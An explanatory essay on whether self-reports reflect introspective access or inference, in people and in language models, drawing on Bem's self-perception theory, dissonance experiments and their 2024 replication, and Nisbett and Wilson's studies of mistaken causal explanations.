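# Self-Knowledge by Self-Interpretation in People and Language Models

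## Four sources a self-report can draw on

Self-knowledge is knowledge of what one feels, believes or wants and, in a looser sense, of why one acted as one did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers since Descartes have taken it to differ markedly from knowledge of other people's minds. Philosophers and psychologists in a rival tradition hold that much of it is self-interpretation, meaning that people infer what is in their own minds from evidence, as they do with anyone else's. The dispute now extends to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can produce fluent explanations of their own answers.

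A tenant looks at two flats and rents the smaller one, on a quiet street, rather than the larger one beside a main road. When a friend asks why, she says, "Quiet matters more to me than space." Her answer is a self-report, which is a statement that a person or a model makes about its own states, reasons or ways of deciding. It may well be true, but a true answer could come from at least four sources, and the friend cannot tell from the wording which one she used.

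### Theory, past choices, background and access

She may be applying a causal theory about why people rent flats. A causal theory is a general belief, often shared by a whole culture, about what kinds of things cause what kinds of responses. Everyone knows that traffic keeps people awake and that many tenants will give up some floor space to avoid it, and she can apply this to herself without recalling anything about her own decision. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people largely explain their own behavior with such theories. An observer who has only a description of the two flats can use the same theory to give the same answer. That answer would be a generic prediction, a guess about an individual based only on what a typical person would do. Generic predictions are often right because most tenants are typical in most respects.

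Or she may look at her own record. Over the past month she turned down three flats near busy roads, two of them bigger than the one she took. She can infer from this that quiet matters a lot to her, even if she doesn't know what she was thinking at the viewings. The psychologist Daryl Bem based a theory of how people know their own attitudes on this kind of inference. An observer who has seen all her choices can draw the same conclusion.

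That inference takes more evidence than one might expect. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, distinguish the weight a person puts on each attribute of a home from the method by which the person turns those weights into a choice. Suppose flats score from 0 to 1 on quiet and on space, and the tenant weights quiet at 0.7 and space at 0.2. The flat she took scores 0.9 for quiet and 0.3 for space, for a total of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69. The flat on the main road scores 0.2 and 0.9, for a total of 0.32. She would have made the same choice if she had ignored space and taken the quieter flat. The two methods lead to different choices only for other pairs of flats. If one flat scores 0.5 and 0.2 and the other 0.4 and 0.9, she would choose the roomier flat by weighing both attributes (0.46 against 0.39), but the quieter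 one by ignoring space. An observer therefore needs to see many of her choices to tell which method she uses, and so does she if she has only her choices to go on.

She can also draw on facts about herself that other people happen not to know. She may remember a miserable year above a bus depot, or know that she sleeps badly. She may have a theory about herself in particular, which need not match what most people are like. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone from Manhattan who infers that they must be unusually willing to trade the size of a home for its location. She is still inferring how she decided rather than observing it, though from more information, and an observer who knew the same background facts could infer the same thing. In practice, nobody can tell an observer everything they remember.

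Finally, she may have noticed herself deciding. The trucks were loud at the second viewing, she felt the extra room stop mattering, and she now reports that. A self-report is introspective in the narrow sense when it draws on the reported state or process itself, not on a theory or on observed behavior. No outside observer has this source. Philosophers usually limit the term to current or very recent states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) does, so an answer she gives a week later is strictly a memory of something she introspected at the time. That memory still counts as access to the process, not as private background, because she is remembering the deciding itself.

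### What beating an observer shows

To find out which source people use, researchers run an observer comparison, in which they compare the accuracy of self-reports with that of outsiders who have specified information. If the self-report is more accurate, it drew on something the observer lacked. The comparison doesn't show what that was, and the possibilities depend entirely on what information the experimenter gave the observer.

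| What the observer has | What the tenant may have used if she is more accurate |
| --- | --- |
| A description of the flats | Her past choices, her private background or access to the process |
| The description and every choice she made | Her private background or access to the process |
| The description, every choice and the background facts | Access to the process |

Even the bottom row supports a conclusion about access only if the observer has all the relevant background, tries as hard as she does, and reasons as well. Morris and colleagues themselves raise the worry about effort, since an observer has less reason to pay attention to somebody else's choices. An inattentive observer can therefore do worse than she does for reasons unrelated to introspection.

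They illustrate the difference between access and inference with a song. You can hear a song playing in your head, or you can infer that one is playing there because you have been humming it. Someone across the room who hears the humming can make the same inference, so naming the right song doesn't show how you knew. If you have kept silent and can still name it, you have used something the other person lacks. You may have heard the song itself, or you may have relied on knowing that this song always gets stuck in your head on Mondays, which is private background that you could have told them.

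A causal link between a state and a report is not enough for introspection either. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She reads it and correctly says that she has a fever. Her fever caused the reading and the reading caused her answer, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer just as well. Song and colleagues use the example to argue against a "lightweight" definition by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, on which a language model introspects whenever it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects that state to the description.

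The thermometer case lacks privileged access, which is information about one's own states or processes that an outside observer with the same external evidence doesn't have. Song and colleagues build this into their definition of introspection for AI. A process counts as introspection if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less, and without special knowledge of the situation. The process need not be perfectly reliable. The definition limits the third party's computation because an engineer with enough time and equipment might be able to measure almost any internal state, and that should not by itself disqualify a system that can report the state with little computation.

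This test is stricter than Comşa and Shanahan's, but it measures only whether someone has an advantage over an outsider, not where that advantage comes from. Applied to people, it would arguably count the tenant's memories of the bus depot as part of introspection, since they give her an easy and reliable way to know her own preferences that a stranger lacks. Song and colleagues offer the definition for practical use with AI systems and say that it will not fit every intuition. To study how people know their own reasons, we have to distinguish private background from access to the process.

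### Ryle's starting point

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, argued that we can explain self-knowledge without assuming privileged access. He held that we learn about ourselves and others by noticing how people behave, especially what they say when they talk without preparation. A speaker keeps track of her own lecture more easily than her listeners do and surprises herself less often, but Ryle called these "differences of degree, not of kind". On this view, the tenant knows her reasons better than her friend does mainly because she is always present when she acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, he accepted that only she can say what she is dreaming, imagining or silently telling herself, but he did not think this made the rest of her mind private.

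### Experiences, attitudes and causes

Ryle's exception suggests that the answer may depend on what the self-report is about. "I can still hear those trucks in my head" is about a current experience. "I would rather have quiet than space" is about an attitude, a category that includes beliefs, desires and preferences. "I took the flat because of the quiet" is about the cause of a behavior. People switch between these subjects in conversation without noticing, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on introspection treats the evidence on each separately, since one mechanism may not give us knowledge of all three.

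Reports about causes are the easiest to check. If the tenant took the flat because of the quiet, she would probably have chosen differently had the street been noisy, and an experimenter can vary the noise and see what tenants do. Reports about causes also face the strongest doubts. Nisbett and Wilson were skeptical about people's knowledge of causes and processes, but they allowed that people can know their attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty". Few philosophers who defend privileged self-knowledge think it is mainly knowledge of causes. Some may agree with the psychologists about causes and reserve the word "introspection" for whatever more trustworthy process gives us knowledge of our attitudes or experiences.

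Reports about attitudes are harder to check than reports about causes, because philosophers have not generally accepted any measure of an attitude as one that overrides the person's own report. People also seem to have a way of answering questions about attitudes that does not work for causes. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that when someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about world politics and not about your mind. The tenant can likewise find out whether she believes the street is quiet by thinking about the street, but this will not tell her whether its quietness made her sign the lease. A weakness of Evans's method is that she may form a new belief on the spot instead of reporting one she already had.

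Even so, we have reason to expect some inference in reports about attitudes. Wanting something is partly being disposed to act, reason and feel in certain ways, and people can't observe a disposition directly. The philosopher Krista Lawlor describes a woman named Katherine who finds the words "have another" running through her mind as she stands by her son's crib. Katherine is directly aware of the words, but she has to work out whether they express a real desire for another child or an idle daydream, for instance by imagining a newborn in her arms and noticing that this makes her happy. A single self-report can therefore combine access with interpretation. Katherine's evidence is private, but she interprets it much as an outsider would if an outsider could have it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further than Nisbett and Wilson, extending the doubt about causes to attitudes in general.

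Philosophers grant privileged access most often for current experiences. Doctors have no behavioral or physiological measure of pain that they generally allow to overrule a patient's report of current pain. But some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Eric Schwitzgebel, argue that most people are badly wrong about their own peripheral vision, because they believe they see a fairly wide area clearly when the clear region covers only one or two degrees and moves about rapidly. If these philosophers are right, people can be wrong about their current experiences, but that would be a separate finding and would not follow from psychologists' research on why people choose flats.

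### The same sources in a language model

A language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it, one small piece at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far and a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, to calculate how likely each possible next piece is. These weights are different from the weights a tenant gives to quiet and space. Developers set them by training the program, which processes an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people, and adjusts the numbers to predict that writing better.

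Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples that a developer has picked. For example, they could fine-tune a model on a thousand examples of choosing the quieter flat. This would change the model's weights, so it would tend to pick quiet flats even when nothing in its input mentions that preference.

Many recent models write a reasoning trace, text that works through the problem in steps, before they answer. The model reads the trace as it writes, so the trace can affect the answer, but it may leave out other things that affected it. A self-explanation is the model's own written account of why it gave an answer. If a user asks for one after the answer, it can't have affected that answer, and the model may or may not draw on an earlier trace to write it.

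All four sources have a counterpart in language models. The training text is full of people explaining why they rented one flat and not another, so a model can produce a plausible reason from general theory alone. It can infer something from its own earlier answers if they are still in the conversation. Developer instructions that the user never sees may give it private background. Finally, its self-explanation might or might not draw on the calculation that produced the answer.

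Experimenters can equip an observer more easily when the subject is a language model than when it is a person. A second model trained on much the same writing will have learned much the same general theories, and an experimenter can give it the whole conversation, including hidden instructions, which nobody can do with a person's memories. If the first model still explains itself better, the advantage probably comes from what training left in its weights or from the computation that produced its behavior. The weights are an awkward case because a model might have learned facts about its own habits during training and repeat them like any other fact, without drawing on the process it is describing.

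## Inferring attitudes from one's own behavior

Daryl Bem set out self-perception theory in a 1967 paper, *Self-Perception*, and the theory's usual wording comes from his 1972 chapter, *Self-Perception Theory*. He proposed that people learn their attitudes, emotions and other inner states partly by inferring them from their behavior and the circumstances in which it occurs. He added that, to the extent that their internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable", people are in the same position as an outside observer, who has only the behavior and circumstances to go on.

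One of Bem's examples is a man who, when asked whether he likes brown bread, replies, "I guess I do, I'm always eating it." His wife could answer for him from the same evidence. Bem saw no need to suppose that the husband also had a private source of knowledge about his taste.

Summaries of the theory often drop the important qualifiers "partly" and "to the extent that". Sivacek, in a critical thesis from 1978, described it as the view that people lack direct knowledge of their internal states and therefore must infer them from behavior. Toothaches refute that version, because people know that a tooth hurts without having to observe their own behavior. Bem's version allows for toothaches because they are strong internal cues. But the theory has no independent measure of cue strength, so if people's attitudes don't follow their behavior in an experiment, a defender can always say that their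 internal cues must have been strong.

Bem drew his reason for expecting weak internal cues from the behaviorist B. F. Skinner's account of how children learn words for inner states. A parent teaching a child to say "it hurts" can see the fall and the tears but not the pain, so the parent has to teach the word from public signs. A child with a scraped knee also has a distinctive feeling to attach the word to. Someone with a mild liking for brown bread may have no such feeling, and would then have to rely mostly on the public signs.

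### One dollar or twenty

Bem most wanted to reinterpret an experiment that already had a well-known explanation. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had male Stanford students spend half an hour putting 12 spools onto a tray, emptying it and refilling it, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. Afterwards the experimenter told each student that the study was really about expectations, and that an assistant normally told the next subject beforehand how enjoyable the tasks were. He told some students that the assistant couldn't come that day and offered them either $1 or $20 to fill in and be on call in future.

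The student then met a young woman in the waiting room who secretly worked for the experimenters. She told him that a friend had found the experiment boring, and most students assured her that it was very interesting. Students in a control group did the tasks but did not have to praise them. Finally, an interviewer asked each student to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting). The interviewer did not know which group the student was in and seemed to be conducting a separate survey for the psychology department.

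Students paid $1 to praise the tasks liked them more than students paid $20 did. The $1 group's average was +1.35, significantly higher than the $20 group's −0.05 and the control group's −0.45. Each group had 20 students.

Festinger and Carlsmith explained this with the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Festinger had published two years earlier. Dissonance is the discomfort people feel when two things they know do not fit together, and it motivates them to resolve the conflict. A student who found the tasks dull but knows he called them fun has such a conflict. The money reduces his dissonance by giving him a reason for what he said. Festinger and Carlsmith proposed that total dissonance depends on D / (D + C), where D is the sum of everything that conflicts with having said it and C is the sum of everything that fits with having said it.

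Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the student's boredom counts for 4, the $1 payment for 1 and the $20 payment for 12. The ratio is then 4/5 = 0.8 for the student paid $1 and 4/16 = 0.25 for the student paid $20. Neither can take back what he told the woman, but either can reduce his discomfort by deciding that the tasks weren't so bad after all, and the student paid $1 has more discomfort to reduce.

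Bem accepted the data but proposed a different mechanism. When the interviewer asks for a rating, the student considers what he knows about the tasks and himself, including that he told someone the tasks were fun. If he received $20, a lot of money in 1959, he would probably have said this whatever he thought, so he can infer little about his attitude from having said it. If he received $1, the money hardly explains why he said it. An observer would conclude that he must have meant it, and the student reaches the same conclusion about himself.

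This inference requires no discomfort. The student also need not have changed his mind, because he may be forming an opinion about spools for the first time. The control group's average rating was only slightly below neutral, which is consistent with many students having no strong opinion, although strong opinions on both sides could produce the same average.

### Observers listen to Bob Downing

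If students rated the tasks by reasoning as an observer would, then observers with the same information should give similar ratings. Bem called this kind of test an interpersonal simulation. For his 1967 paper, he had 75 undergraduates, 25 per condition, listen to a tape about a student named Bob Downing who had done the two tasks. The tape described the tasks in detail without saying whether they were dull. One group estimated Bob's attitude after hearing only this description. Before giving their estimates, the other two groups learned that Bob had accepted money to talk to the next subject, $1 in one group and $20 in the other. Both groups also heard the same speech, in which he told her how enjoyable the tasks had been.

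| | Control | $1 | $20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subjects' own ratings (Festinger and Carlsmith, 20 per group) | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Observers' estimates (Bem, 25 per group) | −1.56 | +0.52 | −1.96 |

The observers reproduced the main result, since they also thought that Bob liked the tasks most when he had received $1. But their estimates were lower than the subjects' ratings in every condition, and the gap between $1 and $20 was 2.48 points for them, compared with 1.40 for the subjects. They apparently gave the money more weight. The simulation shows that an inference from the payment could have produced the pattern, but not that the subjects made that inference.

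The estimates also depend on what observers pay attention to. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who focused on the person attributed his behavior to intrinsic motivation, while observers who focused on his situation attributed it to extrinsic motivation. They likened the first group to people whose attention is on themselves and the second to people whose attention is on their surroundings. An experimenter can therefore change how closely observers match the subjects by directing the observers' attention, even if the facts stay the same.

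### Did subjects remember what they used to think?

Jones and colleagues (1968) and Piliavin and colleagues (1969) objected that Bem's observers did not know what the subject had thought of the tasks before anyone offered him money. An observer who doesn't know Bob's earlier opinion can reasonably infer that only someone who already liked the tasks would praise them for $1, while almost anyone would do it for $20. But a real subject had just spent an hour on the spools and pegs, and presumably knew how he had felt about them. When the critics told observers about the subject's initial attitude, the observers no longer reproduced the dissonance result.

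The guess about who accepts may have been partly right even in the original experiment. Festinger and Carlsmith excluded 11 of their 71 students, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Five of the 11 were suspicious. Of the other four in the $1 group, two told the woman that the experiment was boring, one refused the money, and one demanded her phone number so that he could explain. These four probably liked the tasks less than average. The other two students excluded from the $20 group refused the money. If all six had rated the tasks −3, the average would have fallen to about +0.6 in the $1 group and −0.3 in the $20 group, and the gap between the groups would have been about 0.9 points rather than 1.4.

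Bem and McConnell replied to the critics in 1970 by asking whether subjects still had their earlier attitudes in mind when they gave their ratings. If they did not, telling observers about those attitudes would give the observers evidence that the subjects had not used. They recorded students' views on how much control students should have over the courses a university offers. A week later the students wrote essays against their own position, and the researchers asked some of them to recall their earlier answers. These students' recollections matched their new attitudes rather than their original answers.

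So a subject may not have his old opinion available to compare with his new one, and the critics could not assume that he did. This doesn't settle which theory is right, because people who changed their minds to escape discomfort could also forget what they used to think. They might have remembered their old opinion when they agreed to write the essay, which is when the dissonance would have started, and forgotten it only afterwards. It's also easier to forget an answer on a week-old questionnaire than an hour of turning pegs that ended a few minutes ago.

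### Blaming a pill

The two theories differ more clearly about arousal. Dissonance theorists hold that unpleasant tension drives the change in attitude, whereas Bem's theory explains the change by the behavior and its circumstances alone. In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested for this tension by giving subjects a pill that had no real effect on arousal. They told some subjects that it would make them feel tense, others that it would relax them, and others that they would notice nothing. The subjects then wrote an essay against their own views. Some were clearly free to refuse, and others were not.

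As usual, subjects who expected the pill to have no effect changed their attitudes more when they had a choice. Choice made no difference among those who expected the pill to make them tense, because they could attribute their discomfort to the pill and had no reason to change their minds. Choice had a larger effect than usual among those who expected to feel relaxed, presumably because their tension seemed even stronger when they felt it despite a relaxing pill.

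Bem's explanation has trouble accounting for this result. An observer judging someone's attitude would consider the essay and how freely the person wrote it, but would have no obvious reason to consider the supposed side effects of a pill. The result doesn't show that people have clear access to their own discomfort, either. If Zanna and Cooper were right, their subjects felt tense and used what they had been told about a pill to decide why. Subjects who misjudged the cause were wrong about the source of their tension rather than about an attitude, but they were still interpreting themselves.

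The two sides eventually moved towards treating the theories as explanations of different cases. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that Bem's theory describes what happens when people act in line with their attitudes, and dissonance theory what happens when they act against them. "In line with" covers every position that a person finds acceptable, including ones more extreme than his own. Someone who would like tuition fees to stay the same might accept a 1 percent increase and reject a 50 percent increase. He may infer that he is more open to higher fees than he had thought if he writes an essay for the small increase, but he will feel dissonance if he writes one for the large increase.

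To test this, they gave some subjects an external explanation for any tension they felt, much as Zanna and Cooper had done with the pill. This removed the attitude change in people who had argued for a position they rejected, but not in people who had argued for one they could accept. By this division, dissonance theory probably explains the $1 experiment, since the students called dull tasks fun. But the control group's average rating was only −0.45, so some of the students may have been able to accept "fairly interesting" as a description.

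### The 2024 replication

Most of these experiments used very few people. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists about a hundred earlier studies of induced compliance, the method of getting people to argue against their own views. None had more than 70 participants per condition, and none was preregistered, meaning that the researchers had not publicly committed to a design and analysis in advance. Bem and McConnell had 48 participants across three conditions, Zanna and Cooper had 70 across seven, and Fazio and colleagues had 48 across six. Averages from such small groups can vary a lot by chance, so the evidence on both sides of the dispute is weak by current standards.

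In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, for which they recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper that had only ten students per group and found a very large effect (d = 2.40, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores). Two meta-analyses of such studies had estimated the usual effect at d = 0.81 and d = 0.51.

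Like most studies since the late 1960s, the replication varied freedom of choice instead of payment. Both theories predict that choice has an effect. According to dissonance theory, being ordered to write the essay gives the writer an excuse, just as the $20 payment does. Bem's explanation is that an essay reveals less about the writer's opinion if they were told to write it than if they could have refused.

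Two of the three groups wrote arguments for an unpopular university policy, which in most laboratories was a tuition increase. Experimenters told one of these groups to write the arguments and reminded the other that participation was completely voluntary. The third group received the same reminder but suggested other issues for the university to look into. Most students had rated the policy in a survey at least a week earlier.

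| Average rating (1 to 9) | Free to refuse, argued for the policy | Told to argue for the policy | Free to refuse, wrote about other issues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How free they felt to decline | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |

Whether students had a choice about writing in favor of the policy made no detectable difference to their attitudes (d = −0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04). Students who argued for the policy by choice ended up slightly more favorable to it than students who wrote about something else (d = 0.26). But the students who wrote about something else also became about half a point more favorable, so the essay accounts for only about half of the one-point change among those who wrote it.

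Critics questioned whether the students without a choice had really felt unfree. Their average rating of 4.44 was close to the middle of the scale, and higher than in most earlier studies. Sleegers and colleagues replied that nine earlier studies with even higher ratings had reported support for dissonance theory. The disagreement depends partly on how felt freedom affects attitudes. If attitudes shift gradually as people feel freer, a two-point gap in felt freedom should have produced at least a small difference. But if freedom matters only above some threshold, both groups may have been above it. Researchers have disagreed for decades about which view is right.

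Another group of critics reanalyzed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer also became more favorable toward it. Sleegers and colleagues pointed out that strong opinions could explain this without dissonance. A student who hates higher fees may feel less free when writing in favor of them and also be harder to persuade.

### Explaining the effect that remains

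The small effect of writing the essay still needs an explanation. Vaidis and colleagues consider self-perception, but think the students' feelings count against it because Bem's theory does not involve feelings of conflict or discomfort. Students who argued for the policy by choice rated their feelings of conflict at 2.61 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.89 for those who wrote about other issues, and they also felt somewhat more uncomfortable.

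But this seems weak evidence against Bem, because somebody can dislike writing an essay and still draw a conclusion from having written it. The feelings also don't explain the change in attitude. Among the students who argued for the policy by choice, those who felt more conflicted or uncomfortable ended up less favorable to it. The difference between the two groups grew from 0.46 to 0.51 points when Vaidis and colleagues adjusted for discomfort, and to 0.63 when they adjusted for conflict. If people had changed their minds because of the discomfort, adjusting for it should have made the difference smaller. Vaidis and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to measure emotions, so these results don't refute dissonance theory either, though they give it little support.

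The lack of an effect of choice is a bigger problem for Bem's theory. An observer who learns that a student was told to write an essay should treat it as at least slightly weaker evidence of the student's attitude, but the students showed no sign of discounting their own essays in this way.

The students may instead have persuaded themselves. Festinger and Carlsmith describe earlier studies by Janis and King in which people who improvised a speech for a view they opposed moved further towards it than people who heard the speech or read out a prepared one. Janis and King thought that the speakers had convinced themselves by coming up with new arguments. The students in the replication spent several minutes looking for reasons to raise fees, and they could find the same reasons whether or not they were free to refuse. This would explain an effect of the essay without an effect of choice, though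 the experiment can't confirm it. It would also mean that the students were thinking about tuition fees with a few new arguments in mind, not interpreting themselves, much as Gareth Evans described people answering a question about war by thinking about world politics.

The replication is more relevant to Bem's best-known example than to his general claim. It did not vary payment, so nobody has yet tested the $1 result itself on the same scale. The students also began with clear opinions. They rated the policy at about 1.6 out of 9 in the earlier survey, and Vaidis and colleagues had looked for topics that students considered important and would mostly prefer to argue against. Bem expected people to rely on their behavior when their internal cues are weak, as with the man who is always eating brown bread, so students who strongly oppose higher fees are poorly suited to testing his general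 claim.

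## Explaining oneself with shared causal theories

Bem asked how people know that they like brown bread, while Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked how people know why they like it. They argued that someone explaining a response usually judges what would plausibly cause such a response and reports that as the cause, instead of consulting a memory of how the response came about.

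Other psychologists had already suggested that we are conscious of the results of thinking but not of the thinking itself. George Miller gave the example of a person asked for their mother's maiden name, who remembers it at once but can't say how. Nisbett and Wilson agreed, but noted that the evidence came from research on perception and memory, not on judgments and choices. The view also didn't explain why people have little to say about how they remembered a name but talk fluently about why they took a job or like a friend. If they have no access to the process, these answers must come from somewhere else, and some of them are presumably right.

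### Where plausible causes come from

Suppose a man says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people enjoy parties in general, found that good company is an obvious reason, and quickly checked that his six worst enemies had not been there. On this account, he has not examined how the company affected his enjoyment. His only advantage over an outsider is the check, which draws on private information.

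Nisbett and Wilson name four origins for the causal theories that people use in this way. Some theories come from a culture's explicit rules, as when a driver says she stopped because the light was changing. Others are assumptions that people in a culture share but don't state as rules, for example that flowers please the recipient or that athletes endorse aftershave for the money.

People can also form causal theories from patterns they notice in their own lives. A golfer may believe that he is grouchy whenever he fails to break 100. Nisbett and Wilson are cautious about attributing such beliefs to observation, because the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman had found that people overlook strong correlations they have no reason to expect and see expected correlations that don't exist. The golfer may have started with a theory about golf and moods and then remembered the days that fit.

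Finally, people who have no ready-made theory can invent one by looking for a possible cause whose associations resemble those of the response. Other people with similar associations will tend to pick the same cause. An outsider from the same culture can therefore draw on all four origins except the golfer's kind, which depends on the individual's own history.

Nisbett and Wilson compare this to a shortcut that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described. People who guess whether a man is a librarian compare him with their stereotype of librarians and ignore how few librarians there are. People may likewise pick a cause because it seems to fit the effect, which would lead them to expect large effects to have large causes. Insomniacs tended to blame their sleeplessness on stress or chronic anxiety, and overlooked an overheated room or a cigarette just before bed.

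A cause must also come to mind before anyone can judge whether it is plausible. We should therefore expect people to explain themselves correctly when they noticed the real cause, it seems plausible, and there are few plausible alternatives. If a stranger walks up and hits you, you will know why you dislike him. You will probably find it harder to tell why if you dislike someone because of his tone of voice or because he didn't make a friendly gesture. Explanations should also become more stereotyped over time, because people may forget the real cause but still have the shared causal theory.

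This theory predicts that people's reports will be accurate when the true causes of their responses are plausible and inaccurate when they are not, and that outsiders will generally identify those causes just as well or badly. Poor accuracy alone would not support the theory, since people could have some access to a process and still make mistakes about it.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

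Nisbett and Wilson began with experiments on misattributed arousal, similar to Zanna and Cooper's later study with the pill. In 1970, Michael Storms and Nisbett gave insomniacs a placebo pill to take before bed. Some expected it to make them alert and speed up their hearts, symptoms insomniacs already have. They reported falling asleep 28 percent faster than on earlier nights, presumably because they blamed the pill, rather than their worries, for their arousal. Those who expected the pill to relax them reported taking 42 percent longer.

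When asked why their sleep had changed, subjects in the first group said that an exam was over, that things were improving with a girlfriend, or that they always slept better later in the week. Almost all insisted that they had forgotten about the pill as soon as they took it. They did not recognize the researchers' explanation even when they heard it in full.

In an earlier experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, people who could blame a pill for their palpitations and trembling accepted electric shocks with four times as much current as people who could blame only the shocks. Only 3 of the 12 subjects the researchers interviewed said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. The others typically found the idea interesting and thought many people might react that way, but that they themselves had not.

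The researchers may have been wrong about the reasoning that connected the pill to the behavior. But the groups were told different things about the pill, and this difference must have affected their behavior somehow. Subjects never mentioned what they had been told about the pill when they explained their behavior.

An experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931 shows more directly how plausibility could guide a report. Subjects had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When a subject had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the subject tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other.

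Most subjects could say only something like the idea had dawned on them. A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. When Maier pressed them, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint, the moving cord. But he had first given some subjects another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the moving cord had helped. A weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a moving cord does, so even the subjects who named the real hint may have chosen it because it seemed plausible.

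Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, though an object's position on a table is a very implausible reason for preferring it. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it, virtually all denied that it had mattered.

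### Outsiders make the same mistakes

To find out where mistaken reports come from, Nisbett and Wilson compared them with the guesses of people who had not been in the same situation. In one study, 81 male psychology students memorized a list of word pairs, eight of which were meant to influence their answers in a later task. For example, memorizing "ocean-moon" was expected to make a student more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The cues raised the average frequency of the target answers from 10 percent to 20 percent.

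Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked about the word pairs, about a third said the words had probably affected their answers.

To see whether these students had noticed an influence, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word by dividing the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the cue had influenced. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 40 students memorize a cue and 40 do not, and that 8 of the first group and 4 of the second answer "Tide". The cue then accounts for about 8 − 4 = 4 answers. If 6 students report an influence, the ratio is 6/4 = 150 percent, and some of them are probably mistaken. The actual ratios ranged from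 0 to 244 percent, so for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than had probably experienced it.

Nisbett and Wilson then described the study to outsiders and asked how likely each cue was to affect each answer. The outsiders' estimates correlated positively with the students' reports, although Nisbett and Wilson don't state how strongly. Both the estimates and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the cues' actual effects. Although the students had taken part in the study, they and the outsiders had similar mistaken ideas about which cues would work.

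People also reported influences that did not exist. In another study, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally drowns her baby while washing her. Some read the original extract, and others read a version missing the description of the baby's messy crib, the physical description of the baby, or both. The cuts made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, with averages less than 0.1 points apart on a seven-point scale.

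Even so, 86 percent of the students who had read the passage about the crib said it had increased the impact. Two thirds of those who had read the description of the baby said it had affected them, and most of these thought it had increased the impact. Afterwards, the researchers showed the other students the missing passages and asked what difference they would have made. These students' predictions were very close to the mistaken reports of those who had read the passages in the story.

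A study of electric shocks produced the same pattern. Seventy-five students read a description of an experiment and predicted how much shock they would take in it. For some, the description included a promise of "no permanent damage". The promise had no effect on their predictions, but most of those who read it thought it had, usually by making them more willing. Those who hadn't read it tended to think it would have had the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that in some of their studies that found no effects, subjects may have picked up on what the experimenter seemed to expect. Asking people whether a passage affected them might suggest that it did.

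They also drew on experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are more witnesses. For example, people who hear what sounds like an epileptic seizure in another room are less likely to help if they think others can hear it too. Latané and Darley asked their subjects "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly" whether the other people had influenced them, and the subjects kept saying no. When the researchers described the experiments to new people, those people also predicted that the presence of others wouldn't affect them or anyone else.

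A shared theory may not fully explain the agreement in this case, because, as Nisbett and Wilson point out, both groups might have been reluctant to admit that something so trivial could stop a person from helping. People have no such motive when the question is about detergents and word pairs.

Nisbett and Wilson interpreted these similarities much as Bem had his simulations. They quoted his remark that, if subjects' reports do not differ from observers', there is no need to assume that subjects draw on "a fount of privileged knowledge". The observers must have relied on general beliefs about what influences people, and the subjects could have used the same beliefs.

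### How the situations were chosen

Nisbett and Wilson said they chose most of the situations because they expected people to be wrong about them. They looked for influences that people would miss and for details that people would mistake for causes. We therefore can't use the studies to estimate how often people are wrong about themselves in ordinary life.

But most of the details that the researchers expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect did influence people. Their predictions were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Their theory can explain this, since they were also outsiders and had grown up with much the same beliefs about causes as their subjects.

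Subjects in one study were reasonably good at judging what had affected their ratings of a film. Ninety students watched a short documentary, some with a power saw running in the hall and others with the projector out of focus. Neither problem had a detectable effect on their ratings. Most of the students who saw the blurred film correctly said that the focus had not affected their ratings, and only 27 percent said it had lowered at least one. But 55 percent of those who heard the saw said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

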